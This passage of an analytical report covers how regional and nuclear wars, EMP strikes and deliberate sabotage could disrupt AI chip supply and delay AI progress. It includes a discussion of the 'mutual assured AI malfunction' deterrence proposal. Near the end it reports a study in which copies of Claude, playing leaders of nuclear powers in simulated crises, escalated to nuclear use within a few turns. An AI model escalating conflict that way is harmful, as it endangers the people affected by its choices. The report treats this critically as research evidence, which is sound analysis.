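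Part of the disagreement comes from the scope of the two studies. EPRI modelled a single explosion and examined only the high-voltage transmission system, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from an association of electricity companies. The commission also considered multiple explosions, telecommunications and banking. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton acknowledged that a pulse "would hit everything" and that EPRI still had to study power stations.

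Critics also objected to EPRI's methods. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that a government relying on the study would not put effective protection in place. The review grew out of a meeting of nearly 200 experts from the armed forces, government, universities and industry, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Electricity companies supported EPRI's work and would have to install any protection the government required, and many of the critics work on defence against such attacks. EPRI's laboratory tests are the better evidence on transmission equipment, but they provide little information about a whole economy that has lost both power and communications.

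For chip plants, even EPRI's milder outcome would be serious. Samsung's plant in Texas took more than a month to recover from a power cut that the company knew was coming. A pulse would come without warning and could also damage the control electronics in hundreds of machines. If the machines survived, a plant might recover within a month or two of regaining stable power. If many needed new parts, recovery would depend on a few foreign suppliers, whose own factories might be unharmed.

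A data centre's metal walls and server racks block part of the fast pulse, and its optical fibre does not carry electrical surges. Its power cables, cooling controls and backup generators are more exposed. If a pulse ruined 2,000 of the 100,000 processors in a cluster, the operator could switch those off and keep running the rest, but one failed transformer or cooling system could stop them all. Replacing a transformer can take years, and after a regional attack many owners would be ordering them at the same time.

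As in the Gulf, developers could move their services to other regions only if they found enough chips there. That would be hardest after an explosion over the United States, which has the most data centres. An explosion over East Asia would damage less existing compute but could interrupt the supply of processors and memory at the same time.

### A regional nuclear war and the dispute over soot

Researchers have studied a nuclear war between India and Pakistan more than any other regional nuclear war. Neither country makes leading AI chips, so the direct effect on world supply would be small, though India has many of the engineers who design chips for foreign companies. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates that if each side hit the other's cities with 85 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, industrial output would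 fall by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan.

*Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025) traces how losses in the two countries would spread through trade. Its median estimate of the worldwide loss is $812 billion, about a thirteenth of what Bloomberg Economics expects from a war over Taiwan. The model counts only deaths and destroyed industry as starting losses, not changes in the climate, which could matter far more.

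Nuclear explosions would cool the climate by setting cities on fire, which produces black soot. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can remain for years because no rain falls there, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which makes them rise higher. They spread around the world and block sunlight, which cools the surface, reduces rainfall and shortens growing seasons.

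In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on cities in the subtropics, with less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, would cause significant cooling for years. Later studies often assume that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, cites research in which that amount lowers the average global temperature by up to 1.8°C, rainfall by up to 8%, and average production of major crops by 3% to 16%, depending on the crop.

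Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. That toll is much higher than the crop losses alone suggest, partly because the estimate covers wars that produce considerably more than 5 million tonnes of soot. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, it also assumes that the international food trade stops completely and that people adapt little.

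In an economic model by Hochman and colleagues (2022), trade continues and farmers can switch from livestock and vegetables to staple crops. According to Jehn's summary, staple prices jump but soon fall again. The model leaves out all direct damage from the bombs, so it is probably too optimistic. Farmers could also plant hardier varieties. PreventionWeb describes maize research in which this raised production by 10% compared with no adaptation, though suitable seed might be scarce.

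The Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the climate for the same 100-bomb scenario. It found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that the simulated fires released about 4 million tonnes of carbon, close to Robock's 5 million, but that it did not stay in the air. The two teams therefore disagree more about how much soot reaches the stratosphere than about how much the fires produce.

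A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, can send smoke much higher than a line of flames moving with the wind. Whether one forms depends on the weather and the amount of fuel. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement between Robock's group and Reisner's team to their assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Robock's group published a critical comment on the Los Alamos paper, and Reisner's team defended its results in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019), but the exchange did not resolve the disagreement.

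A third study suggests that both results are possible. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, modelled the smoke from individual fires and then its effect on the climate. ZME Science reports that fires in dense city centres lowered the global temperature by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This suggests that the climate effect depends largely on where the bombs fall and what the buildings there contain.

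Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have a stake in the result because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. But where scientists work does not show whether their fire models are right, and the Livermore study fits Ross's account poorly because a weapons laboratory found substantial cooling in one of its cases.

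The National Academies did not choose between the teams in 2025. They named fires and their emissions, along with human behaviour, among the most uncertain parts of the subject, and recommended that the modelling groups run common tests. More recent work has not resolved the question. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* finds about 1°C of cooling in the northern hemisphere in the year after a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, but it assumes 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

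The difference is large for AI compute. If Los Alamos is right, a war in South Asia would affect the chip industry mainly through trade and finance, and most chip plants would keep running. Food becomes the main concern if Robock's group is right, even in countries that no bomb has hit. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all import much of their food. They are rich enough to outbid most other buyers, as chipmakers did for helium in 2026, but that would help only if exporting countries were still willing to sell.

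A regional war elsewhere could do far more direct damage. Regardless of any effect on the climate, a war on the Korean peninsula could endanger the SK Hynix and Samsung plants that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

### A large exchange and the loss of industry

A large nuclear exchange would immediately destroy some of the world's AI chips. Stoutland and colleagues list northern Virginia, Beijing and London as the world's largest data-centre hubs, and all three are in countries with nuclear weapons. Some AI campuses are far from big cities and might escape the blasts, but they would still need electricity, spare parts and staff.

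Blouin and colleagues have made the most direct estimate of nuclear war's effect on industry. They calculated the area each weapon would destroy and compared it with a map of industrial sites. To convert destroyed sites into lost output, they fitted a power law to seven past disruptions, ranging from hurricanes to the Second World War. Its form is L = aDᵇ, where D is the share of facilities destroyed and L is the share of output lost. If b were 0.5, for instance, four times as much destruction would only double the loss, so the first few per cent of facilities destroyed would reduce output the most.

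In the scenario, Russia fires 2,030 warheads at the United States and suffers proportionate damage itself. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. If the two countries account for a fifth of world industry, their losses make up about 12 percentage points of the global decline. The other 8 or more points come from factories elsewhere that lose suppliers and customers.

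The method relies on very few cases, and none resembles a nuclear war. After a hurricane, undamaged regions send help, and the government still functions. The estimate also leaves out financial panic, electromagnetic pulses and attacks on other NATO countries, all of which would increase the loss. Jehn, who co-wrote an earlier version, reports that it found destroying about 3% of the world's industrial capacity would cut output by 24%. The exact ratio is doubtful, but the accidents at chip plants also showed that a little damage can stop a much larger amount of production.

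How long recovery would take is even less certain. Researchers published more than 30 studies of the question between the 1950s and the 1980s. Stoutland and colleagues describe a 1973 model in which American output returned to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years of a very large attack. A 1987 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead found that a limited attack on the energy industry could cripple the economy for decades and leave most Americans to starve.

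The models differ mainly in what they assume would still work after an attack. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that property rights, money and markets would survive, and that the remaining factories could get what they needed. The 1987 study modelled the links between industries, so a loss of fuel disrupted transport and then everything that needed transport. That approach is closer to how chipmaking works. All these studies date from the 1980s or earlier, and nobody has done a comparable one for an economy that runs on data centres.

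People might be harder to replace than buildings. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, observed in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that rural people would be more likely to survive, and that the survivors would lack some key industrial and technical skills. Chip engineering might be among the lost skills, since chip engineers mostly live in and around cities.

The climate effects would also be much greater. Xia and colleagues model up to 150 million tonnes of soot and estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. The Los Alamos study simulated only a regional war, so it does not refute that figure, but the doubts it raises about how high smoke rises apply here too. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) add that damage to the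 ozone layer could make it very dangerous to spend time outdoors without protection. Crews repairing power lines would be among those at risk.

A government facing famine would have little reason to give electricity and fuel to a chip plant, though it might keep some existing computers running for communications or for planning the food supply.

### Why the supply chain could stop while most plants still stood

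Most of the world's chip plants are in East Asia, so more than half could survive a war between the United States and Russia. They would probably stop production anyway, because no country makes everything an advanced plant uses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD's estimate that chip production can involve more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

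Suppose a chip needs 500 inputs, each from a single supplier with a 99% chance of surviving the war. If the losses are independent, the chance that every input is still available is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With two suppliers for each input, the chance that both fail is 0.01², or 0.01%, and the chance of having all 500 inputs rises to 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Real supply chains are somewhere in between. Stockpiles cover some shortages, and engineers can find substitutes for some materials. But a second supplier helps much less if the same event can stop both. For example, three of the main producers of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, are the Japanese companies JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu.

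Models of smaller shocks show why the surviving suppliers might not fill the gap. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) finds that increased production in other countries eases the loss of Qatari gas, but that most of the benefit goes to a few large economies and little reaches India or Pakistan. In the network model of an Indian–Pakistani war, losses outside the two countries disappear if their trading partners can shift all of their trade with the two to other countries. Buyers of wheat or cloth might manage part of such a switch, but a chip plant could not replace ASML, the only maker of EUV machines.

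A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might not hit Taiwan, and TSMC's buildings could be intact with their engineers still at work. But within weeks the company would run short of parts and technical support from America and Europe, and many of its largest customers would have stopped ordering. Taiwan would also have to put securing fuel and food ahead of making processors. It would still need to import nearly all its energy, and Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) find in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* that a severe loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50% to 100% in many countries.

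Data centres in countries far from the fighting could last longer than the chip plants, because processors keep working without new deliveries as long as they have power and cooling. If 5% of the working processors failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 60% would still work after ten years. Operators could keep processors running longer by taking parts from broken machines, but AI compute would shrink every year until someone could make advanced chips again.

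## Calculation and theory: how far attacks would delay AI development

Most attacks short of a nuclear war would slow the growth of AI compute without reversing it. A simple equation turns such a loss into a delay:

compute next year = compute this year − retirements − losses + new deliveries

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and would normally have 230 a year later. If no chips were retired, manufacturers would deliver 130 units during that year. Retirements have little effect on this figure while growth is this fast, because chips more than four years old make up less than 4% of the total.

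An attack that destroys 5 units causes a delay of about three weeks, the time the stock needs to grow back to 100. If deliveries continue as planned, the delay then shrinks, because 5 missing units matter less in a larger total. At the end of the year, the world has 225 units instead of 230 and is about ten days behind.

Losing 90% of the year's deliveries causes a much longer delay. Only 13 units arrive, so the year ends with 113. Growing from 113 to 230 at the normal rate takes ln(230/113) ÷ ln(2.3) = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

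### Current growth rates

The 2.3-fold growth in this example matches an older Epoch AI estimate for Nvidia's chips since 2019. Epoch AI's estimate for all major chip designers is about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The latest figure in its *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold in a year.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power would eventually grow at the same rate.

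| Yearly growth of the stock | Delay from losing 5% of the stock | Stock after losing 90% of a year's deliveries | Delay from the lost deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 22 days | 113 instead of 230 (51% less) | 10.2 months |
| 2.6 times | 20 days | 116 instead of 260 (55% less) | 10.1 months |
| 3.3 times | 16 days | 123 instead of 330 (63% less) | 9.9 months |

When computing power is growing faster, an attack on its supply causes a larger shortfall but barely changes the delay. If almost no new computing power arrives for a year, the world falls almost a year behind, whatever the usual growth rate.

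A 90% loss is close to the worst case. If deliveries fell by 62%, which is Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the stock would reach 161 instead of 260 and the delay would be six months.

The shortage would also take time to appear, because data-centre owners could keep installing chips they had already bought for three to six months after the plants stopped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of those were probably running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one.

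### What happens after the plants restart

The ten-month delay assumes that the stock returns to its old growth rate as soon as the bad year is over. Under the original plan, with the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, deliveries of 416 units in the second year would have raised it from 260 to 676. If the plants could somehow still deliver all 416, the stock would reach 532 and the delay would shrink to three months. If they delivered only 160 a year, the amount planned for the first year, the delay would be 11 months at the end of the second year and more than 17 at the end of the third.

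Lasting damage to chipmaking therefore matters much more than a single bad year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about AI capabilities, which it measures by time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Halving the time horizon once would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while halving the horizon's growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

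Strikes on data centres mostly resemble the one-off loss, while the destruction of chip plants could slow growth for years.

### From fewer chips to weaker AI

A delay in compute is not necessarily an equal delay in what AI can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the two with a pair of equations. One is Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. The other describes how algorithms improve:

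dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows steadily, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to a slowdown in OpenAI's spending forecasts. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. The team also compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute varies. The results broadly fitted the theory but levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the team doesn't treat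 the results as decisive.

This model can be adapted to a war, although it was not designed for one. Under the proportional rule, the ten-month delay in compute would cause a ten-month delay in capabilities. However, the rule describes steady growth, and a sudden halt to that growth would affect algorithms more gradually, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms normally become about 3.5 times as efficient in a year. If β is 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute improvement every year, so algorithms would still become about 2.25 times as efficient with experimental compute frozen. With 16% more training compute as well, AI would be about seven months behind schedule after a year, instead of ten. The rest of the delay would appear later, because researchers would still have fewer chips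 for experiments than planned.

Recent progress suggests that even this may overstate the delay. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR, the research organisation that created the measure, now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Growth in the world's compute has not sped up similarly, so something else must be contributing, such as better algorithms or AI's own help with research. Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips.

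### Who would get the remaining chips

The equation treats the world's compute as one pool, but developers would have to divide their chips between improving their models and running them for customers. Suppose a company uses half of its 100 units for each. If customer demand rises by 40% and no new chips arrive, the company can raise its prices, turn customers away or cut research from 50 units to 30. Public information on this division is only beginning to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and serving users.

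Leading developers could also outbid everyone else for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers used less than half, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock stopped growing and two companies with 20% of it rented another 20%, their compute would double. OpenAI's compute has recently quadrupled each year, so doubling would match six months of growth at that rate. Smaller developers, universities and ordinary businesses would lose access to those chips. The effect on the most advanced models could therefore be much smaller than the effect on AI use in general.

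Governments might go further and assign chips to a national project. War has accelerated technology before, as when the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for about 0.4% of American GDP. But investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI compares to 3% of American GDP. Government money on the Manhattan Project's scale would add little to that, and it could not buy processors that nobody was making. A government would probably help AI development more by reassigning existing chips, electricity and engineers than by spending money.

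Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe how such a contest could develop. In their model, a country's AI power depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and growth stops when any one of these runs short. A rival can try to worsen any of these shortages, but the threat may lead the country to put more resources into AI. The model has no numbers yet, so it can't be used to estimate whether the damage would outweigh the extra effort. But it explains why the stock-and-flow equation is too optimistic in one respect, since chips that reach a data centre add nothing if the engineers have left or the power company can't supply it.

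Investors might also pull out. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash generated by their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building, which would be harder in the financial panic that economists expect from a Taiwan war. Lost investment would do little extra damage while the shortage of chips constrained companies more than the shortage of money. It would matter more during the recovery, when chipmakers would need customers willing to pay for new plants.

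### Who would gain if Taiwan stopped

American developers would lose more new chips than Chinese developers if Taiwan's plants stopped, but they would start far ahead. A 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers put the American share of computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, according to Human Progress, a website that quotes Epoch AI's findings. Suppose both countries' computing power normally grows 2.6-fold a year, and a war cuts the American supply of new chips by 90% and the Chinese supply by half. If the 2025 world total is set at 100, the American stock would rise from 75 to 87 in a year and the Chinese stock from 15 to 27, so the American lead would shrink from 5:1 to about 3:1.

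China could catch up in model quality much sooner than in hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that most people measure the American lead in months, so even a six-month delay could matter if Chinese developers stayed on schedule. Beijing also seems to be preparing to do without Taiwan's chip plants. Its regulators are considering a proposal to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad.

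This relative gain depends on China's own plants surviving the war intact and on export controls not tightening much further. China's chipmakers still use foreign machines and materials, and a war would probably end most of the remaining legal trade in both. New controls would also determine who received the chips that plants outside Taiwan could still make, and the United States would have strong reason to keep them for itself and its allies.

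Companies that already own many chips would also gain, at least while they still had electricity. Tight supply raised rental prices for AI processors by about 30% in early 2026, even without a war over Taiwan.

### Forecasts that include a war

Few forecasts of AI progress give war an explicit probability. The best-known exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. The paper puts the chance of a severe war at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042 at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war prevents transformative AGI from arriving by 2043, which leaves a 70% chance that war does not prevent it.

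War is one of ten steps in the calculation, which also covers algorithms, cheap robots, regulation and pandemics. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Leaving out the war step would raise the result to about 0.6%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

Critics object that multiplying a long chain of probabilities almost always produces a small number and can leave out other routes to the same result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they considered such routes and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already succeeded. The war estimate therefore has to assume a huge expansion of chip production, and in a world that had achieved it, Taiwan would probably matter less. In discussion after publication, the authors' side accepted that this was a good criticism and that the estimate might rely too much on where chips are made today.

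Another objection is that the calculation includes events that could delay AI but none that could speed it up. One critic added three of these, including an international race, and gave each a 5% chance of putting AI back on track. This raised the overall probability of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. A war could be one of those events. When asked, the authors' side guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

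The war estimate also depends on the deadline. If every year carries the same risk, a 40% chance of war over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If transformative AI is likely within a few years, there is less time for a war to delay it. A ten-month delay prevents AI from arriving by 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last ten months before the deadline. For a severe war to have a 75% chance of preventing AI by 2043, it would need to stop progress for many years, or AI development would already need to be behind schedule.

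The 2025 forecasts that deal most directly with compute are about slowdowns in spending, not wars. They support the idea that a long interruption would substantially delay AI development, but they don't help estimate how likely one is.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses attacks meant to delay AI development, unlike the wars covered so far, where delay is a side effect. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rivals would have a reason to stop a country from building it, because that country might use it to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

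Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country expects rivals to sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence first, so no country tries. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

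The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary" because the earlier steps should be enough. Their argument depends on rivals being able to see a dangerous project, disable it, convince its owner that they would do so, and avoid starting a larger war.

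### Seeing a dangerous project

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what they are being used for, because the same building can switch from training a new model to answering customers' questions within a day. The 86 large sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Intelligence agencies presumably know about many more sites, but even a complete map would not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms.

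Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to fill much of this gap. They also want countries to accept inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a site's activity and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they describe this technology as speculative. Countries would have a reason to cooperate, because openness would protect ordinary data centres from being mistaken for dangerous projects.

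Critics doubt that the warning would come in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that countries need to set their red lines earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that improves itself with little human help. Rivals might have too little time to respond once they confirmed that this had begun. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and argued that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. Nuclear deterrence has lasted despite considerable ambiguity, but an error about AI could be more likely because a dangerous training run is much harder to recognise than a missile launch.

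There may also be no single moment when AI becomes decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a slightly better system might give little military advantage, and that dominance might require a very large lead. Rivals would then face a long series of small advances. An attack over any one of them would look excessive, but rivals that ignored them all could eventually fall far behind.

### Disabling the project

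Hendrycks and colleagues make a strong case that a large AI project is hard to protect completely. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

It is less clear how long the sabotage would delay AI development. If it ruined half the chips of a developer whose compute normally quadrupled every year, the developer would lose six months of growth. The company could shorten the delay by renting chips elsewhere. Saved copies of the model would also limit the loss from a corrupted training run, provided the engineers knew which copy was clean. The strikes on Yandex took its supercomputers out of service for at least two weeks, but apparently left them intact. Rivals would probably have to attack repeatedly,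 or make further attacks seem certain, to prevent superintelligence rather than postpone it.

How far an attack would delay AI development depends on how much progress requires hardware. The model by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that experiments need ever more compute, which rules out rapid progress from software alone. Under that assumption, sabotaging a cluster causes a substantial delay. If AI systems could instead improve themselves quickly on a fixed number of chips, a small surviving cluster might be enough to continue, and the attackers would have much less time to find it. MAIM therefore works least well against rapid self-improvement, the scenario its supporters fear most.

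### Making the threat believable

A simple game shows why the threat of sabotage might work even if sabotage often fails. *Against racing to AGI* gives one version, in which two countries each get 3 points if neither races to build human-level AI and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore gains a point by racing.

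Now suppose the rival sabotages a lone racer with probability p, leaving the racer with 1 point. Racing is then worth 4 − 3p points on average, which is less than 3 when p is above one-third. With these invented numbers, deterrence works if the racer expects sabotage to succeed more than a third of the time. The calculation leaves out the saboteur's own losses. The saboteur would also have to believe that stopping the project was worth the risk of retaliation.

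Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, examined this part of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). For deterrence to work if the United States were ahead, China would have to believe that American superintelligence would leave it powerless and be willing to act, and the United States would have to back down instead of fighting. None of these is certain, and leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to risk a war over it.

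Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for a saboteur. But an attack that looks like an accident deters nobody, because the victim just tries again. To deter, a saboteur must reveal at least some of its ability, which gives the victim a chance to repair the weakness and a reason to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to state clearly in advance how they would respond. This makes their threats more credible, but leaders who have publicly promised to act may find it harder to back down.

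### Avoiding a wider war

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They pointed out that under nuclear deterrence a country threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM it threatens to attack first to stop a rival from gaining a capability. That makes MAIM closer to preventive war, which a country may be tempted to start before its rival becomes too strong.

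Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and much of their proposal aims to contain it. They want better cyberattacks so that countries don't need missiles, and data centres far from cities so that any missile strikes would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify large AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

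The standoff could be less stable with more than two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single alarmed rival could be enough to disable a project. If four rivals each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project dangerous, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that credible threats can make a crisis worse. Language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. When two copies of Anthropic's Claude faced each other, both sides' threats were credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because the players were language models and no real country was at stake. It does show that credibility alone does not guarantee restraint, an old criticism of deterrence theory.

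The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence for or against this premise, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they hit data centres. No nuclear power is known to have bombed another's AI data centre in peacetime.

*Against racing to AGI* also argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence directly, for example by helping one country find another's missiles and submarines. A crisis over AI might then begin when both sides already feared a surprise nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a temporary standoff, during which countries would have an incentive to agree on verification. Their argument supports MAIM more strongly as a way to gain time for an agreement than as a way to keep the peace for decades.

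### What dispersed data centres change

Spreading chips over many sites makes physical attacks less effective. The 86 sites that Epoch tracks each hold about 0.5% of the world's AI compute on average. An attacker would have to destroy around ten average sites to remove 5%, which would delay global compute growth by less than three weeks. That many attacks would be very hard to present as a limited response.

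But the largest sites hold a growing share of the world's computing power. The largest known site had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, or up to 3.5% of the world's total. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's total. Because large training runs need fast links between chips, a single project can be much more concentrated than the industry as a whole.

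Dispersal protects less against software sabotage than against physical attack, since many sites may run the same programs and follow instructions from the same staff. It could make the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer even more attractive than missiles. It would also make a secret project harder to recognise, because a cluster among dozens of ordinary sites would attract less attention than one enormous campus.

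Dispersal also would not affect both sides equally. One Huawei site in China that Epoch tracks has only 7% of the capacity of the largest site. If China generally relied on smaller sites, physical strikes would threaten American projects more than Chinese ones.

Companies and host governments want to protect their investments, while MAIM depends on large AI projects staying vulnerable. The protective measures that the UAE is considering make sense against Iranian drones, but a rival worried about superintelligence could see them as preparation for a project that nobody could stop.

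## Market evidence: share prices, options and insurance

Anyone who buys shares in TSMC is in effect betting on peace in Taiwan, so share prices, option prices and insurance premiums should reveal something about how likely investors think a war is. So far they have given very different signals. Share prices barely moved when China held large drills around Taiwan or when Iran hit Amazon's data centres, while war insurance for Gulf property became about 20 times as expensive within five weeks.

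### How a share price includes the risk of war

In the simplest model, a share is worth an average of its value in peace and its value after a war, weighted by the chance of each:

price = (1 − p) × value in peace + p × value after a war

Suppose a company is worth 100 in peace and 20 after a war, and the chance of war is 2% a year. The chance of war within ten years is then 18.3%, so the price is 0.817 × 100 + 0.183 × 20 = 85.4. The shares should trade about 15% lower than they would if war were impossible.

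The discount depends heavily on how many years the investor counts. Over three years, p is 5.9% and the discount is less than 5%. An investor who counts all future profits should apply a much larger discount. Suppose the company pays its owners 4 a year, growing steadily, and investors require a return 4 percentage points above that growth rate. The company is then worth 100 in peace. With a permanent 2% yearly risk of its value falling to 20, its price V satisfies 0.04V = 4 + 0.02 × (20 − V), so V is about 73, a discount of 27%.

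Investors may also want extra compensation for a loss that comes when they can least afford it. In a war over Taiwan, many shareholders would also lose their jobs or other savings. If they treat a 2% yearly risk of war as 4%, the ten-year discount rises from 15% to 27%.

### Why the discount does not reveal the probability

Reversing the calculation requires knowing what the company would be worth with no risk of war, which nobody can observe, and what it would be worth after a war. Even if everyone agreed that the discount was 15%, it would fit very different beliefs about how likely a war is and how much value the company would lose in one.

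| Value after a war (peace = 100) | Chance of war over ten years | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 36.6% | 4.5% |

A share's value after a war also depends on who owns it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many foreign investors lost access to their Russian shares, and the index company MSCI removed those shares from its indices at a price of effectively zero, even though most of the companies kept operating. Foreigners own most of TSMC, and they could lose their entire investment even if its plants survived.

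Comparing TSMC with another chip company doesn't solve the problem, because most of its peers depend on Taiwan too. If a war would cut TSMC's share price from 100 to 20 and Nvidia's from 100 to 40, the same 18.3% chance of war would put TSMC at about 85 and Nvidia at about 89. The gap is only about 4%, although the risk has lowered both prices by more than 10%. An actual gap of that size could just as easily come from different expectations about profits.

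### Share prices around drills and strikes

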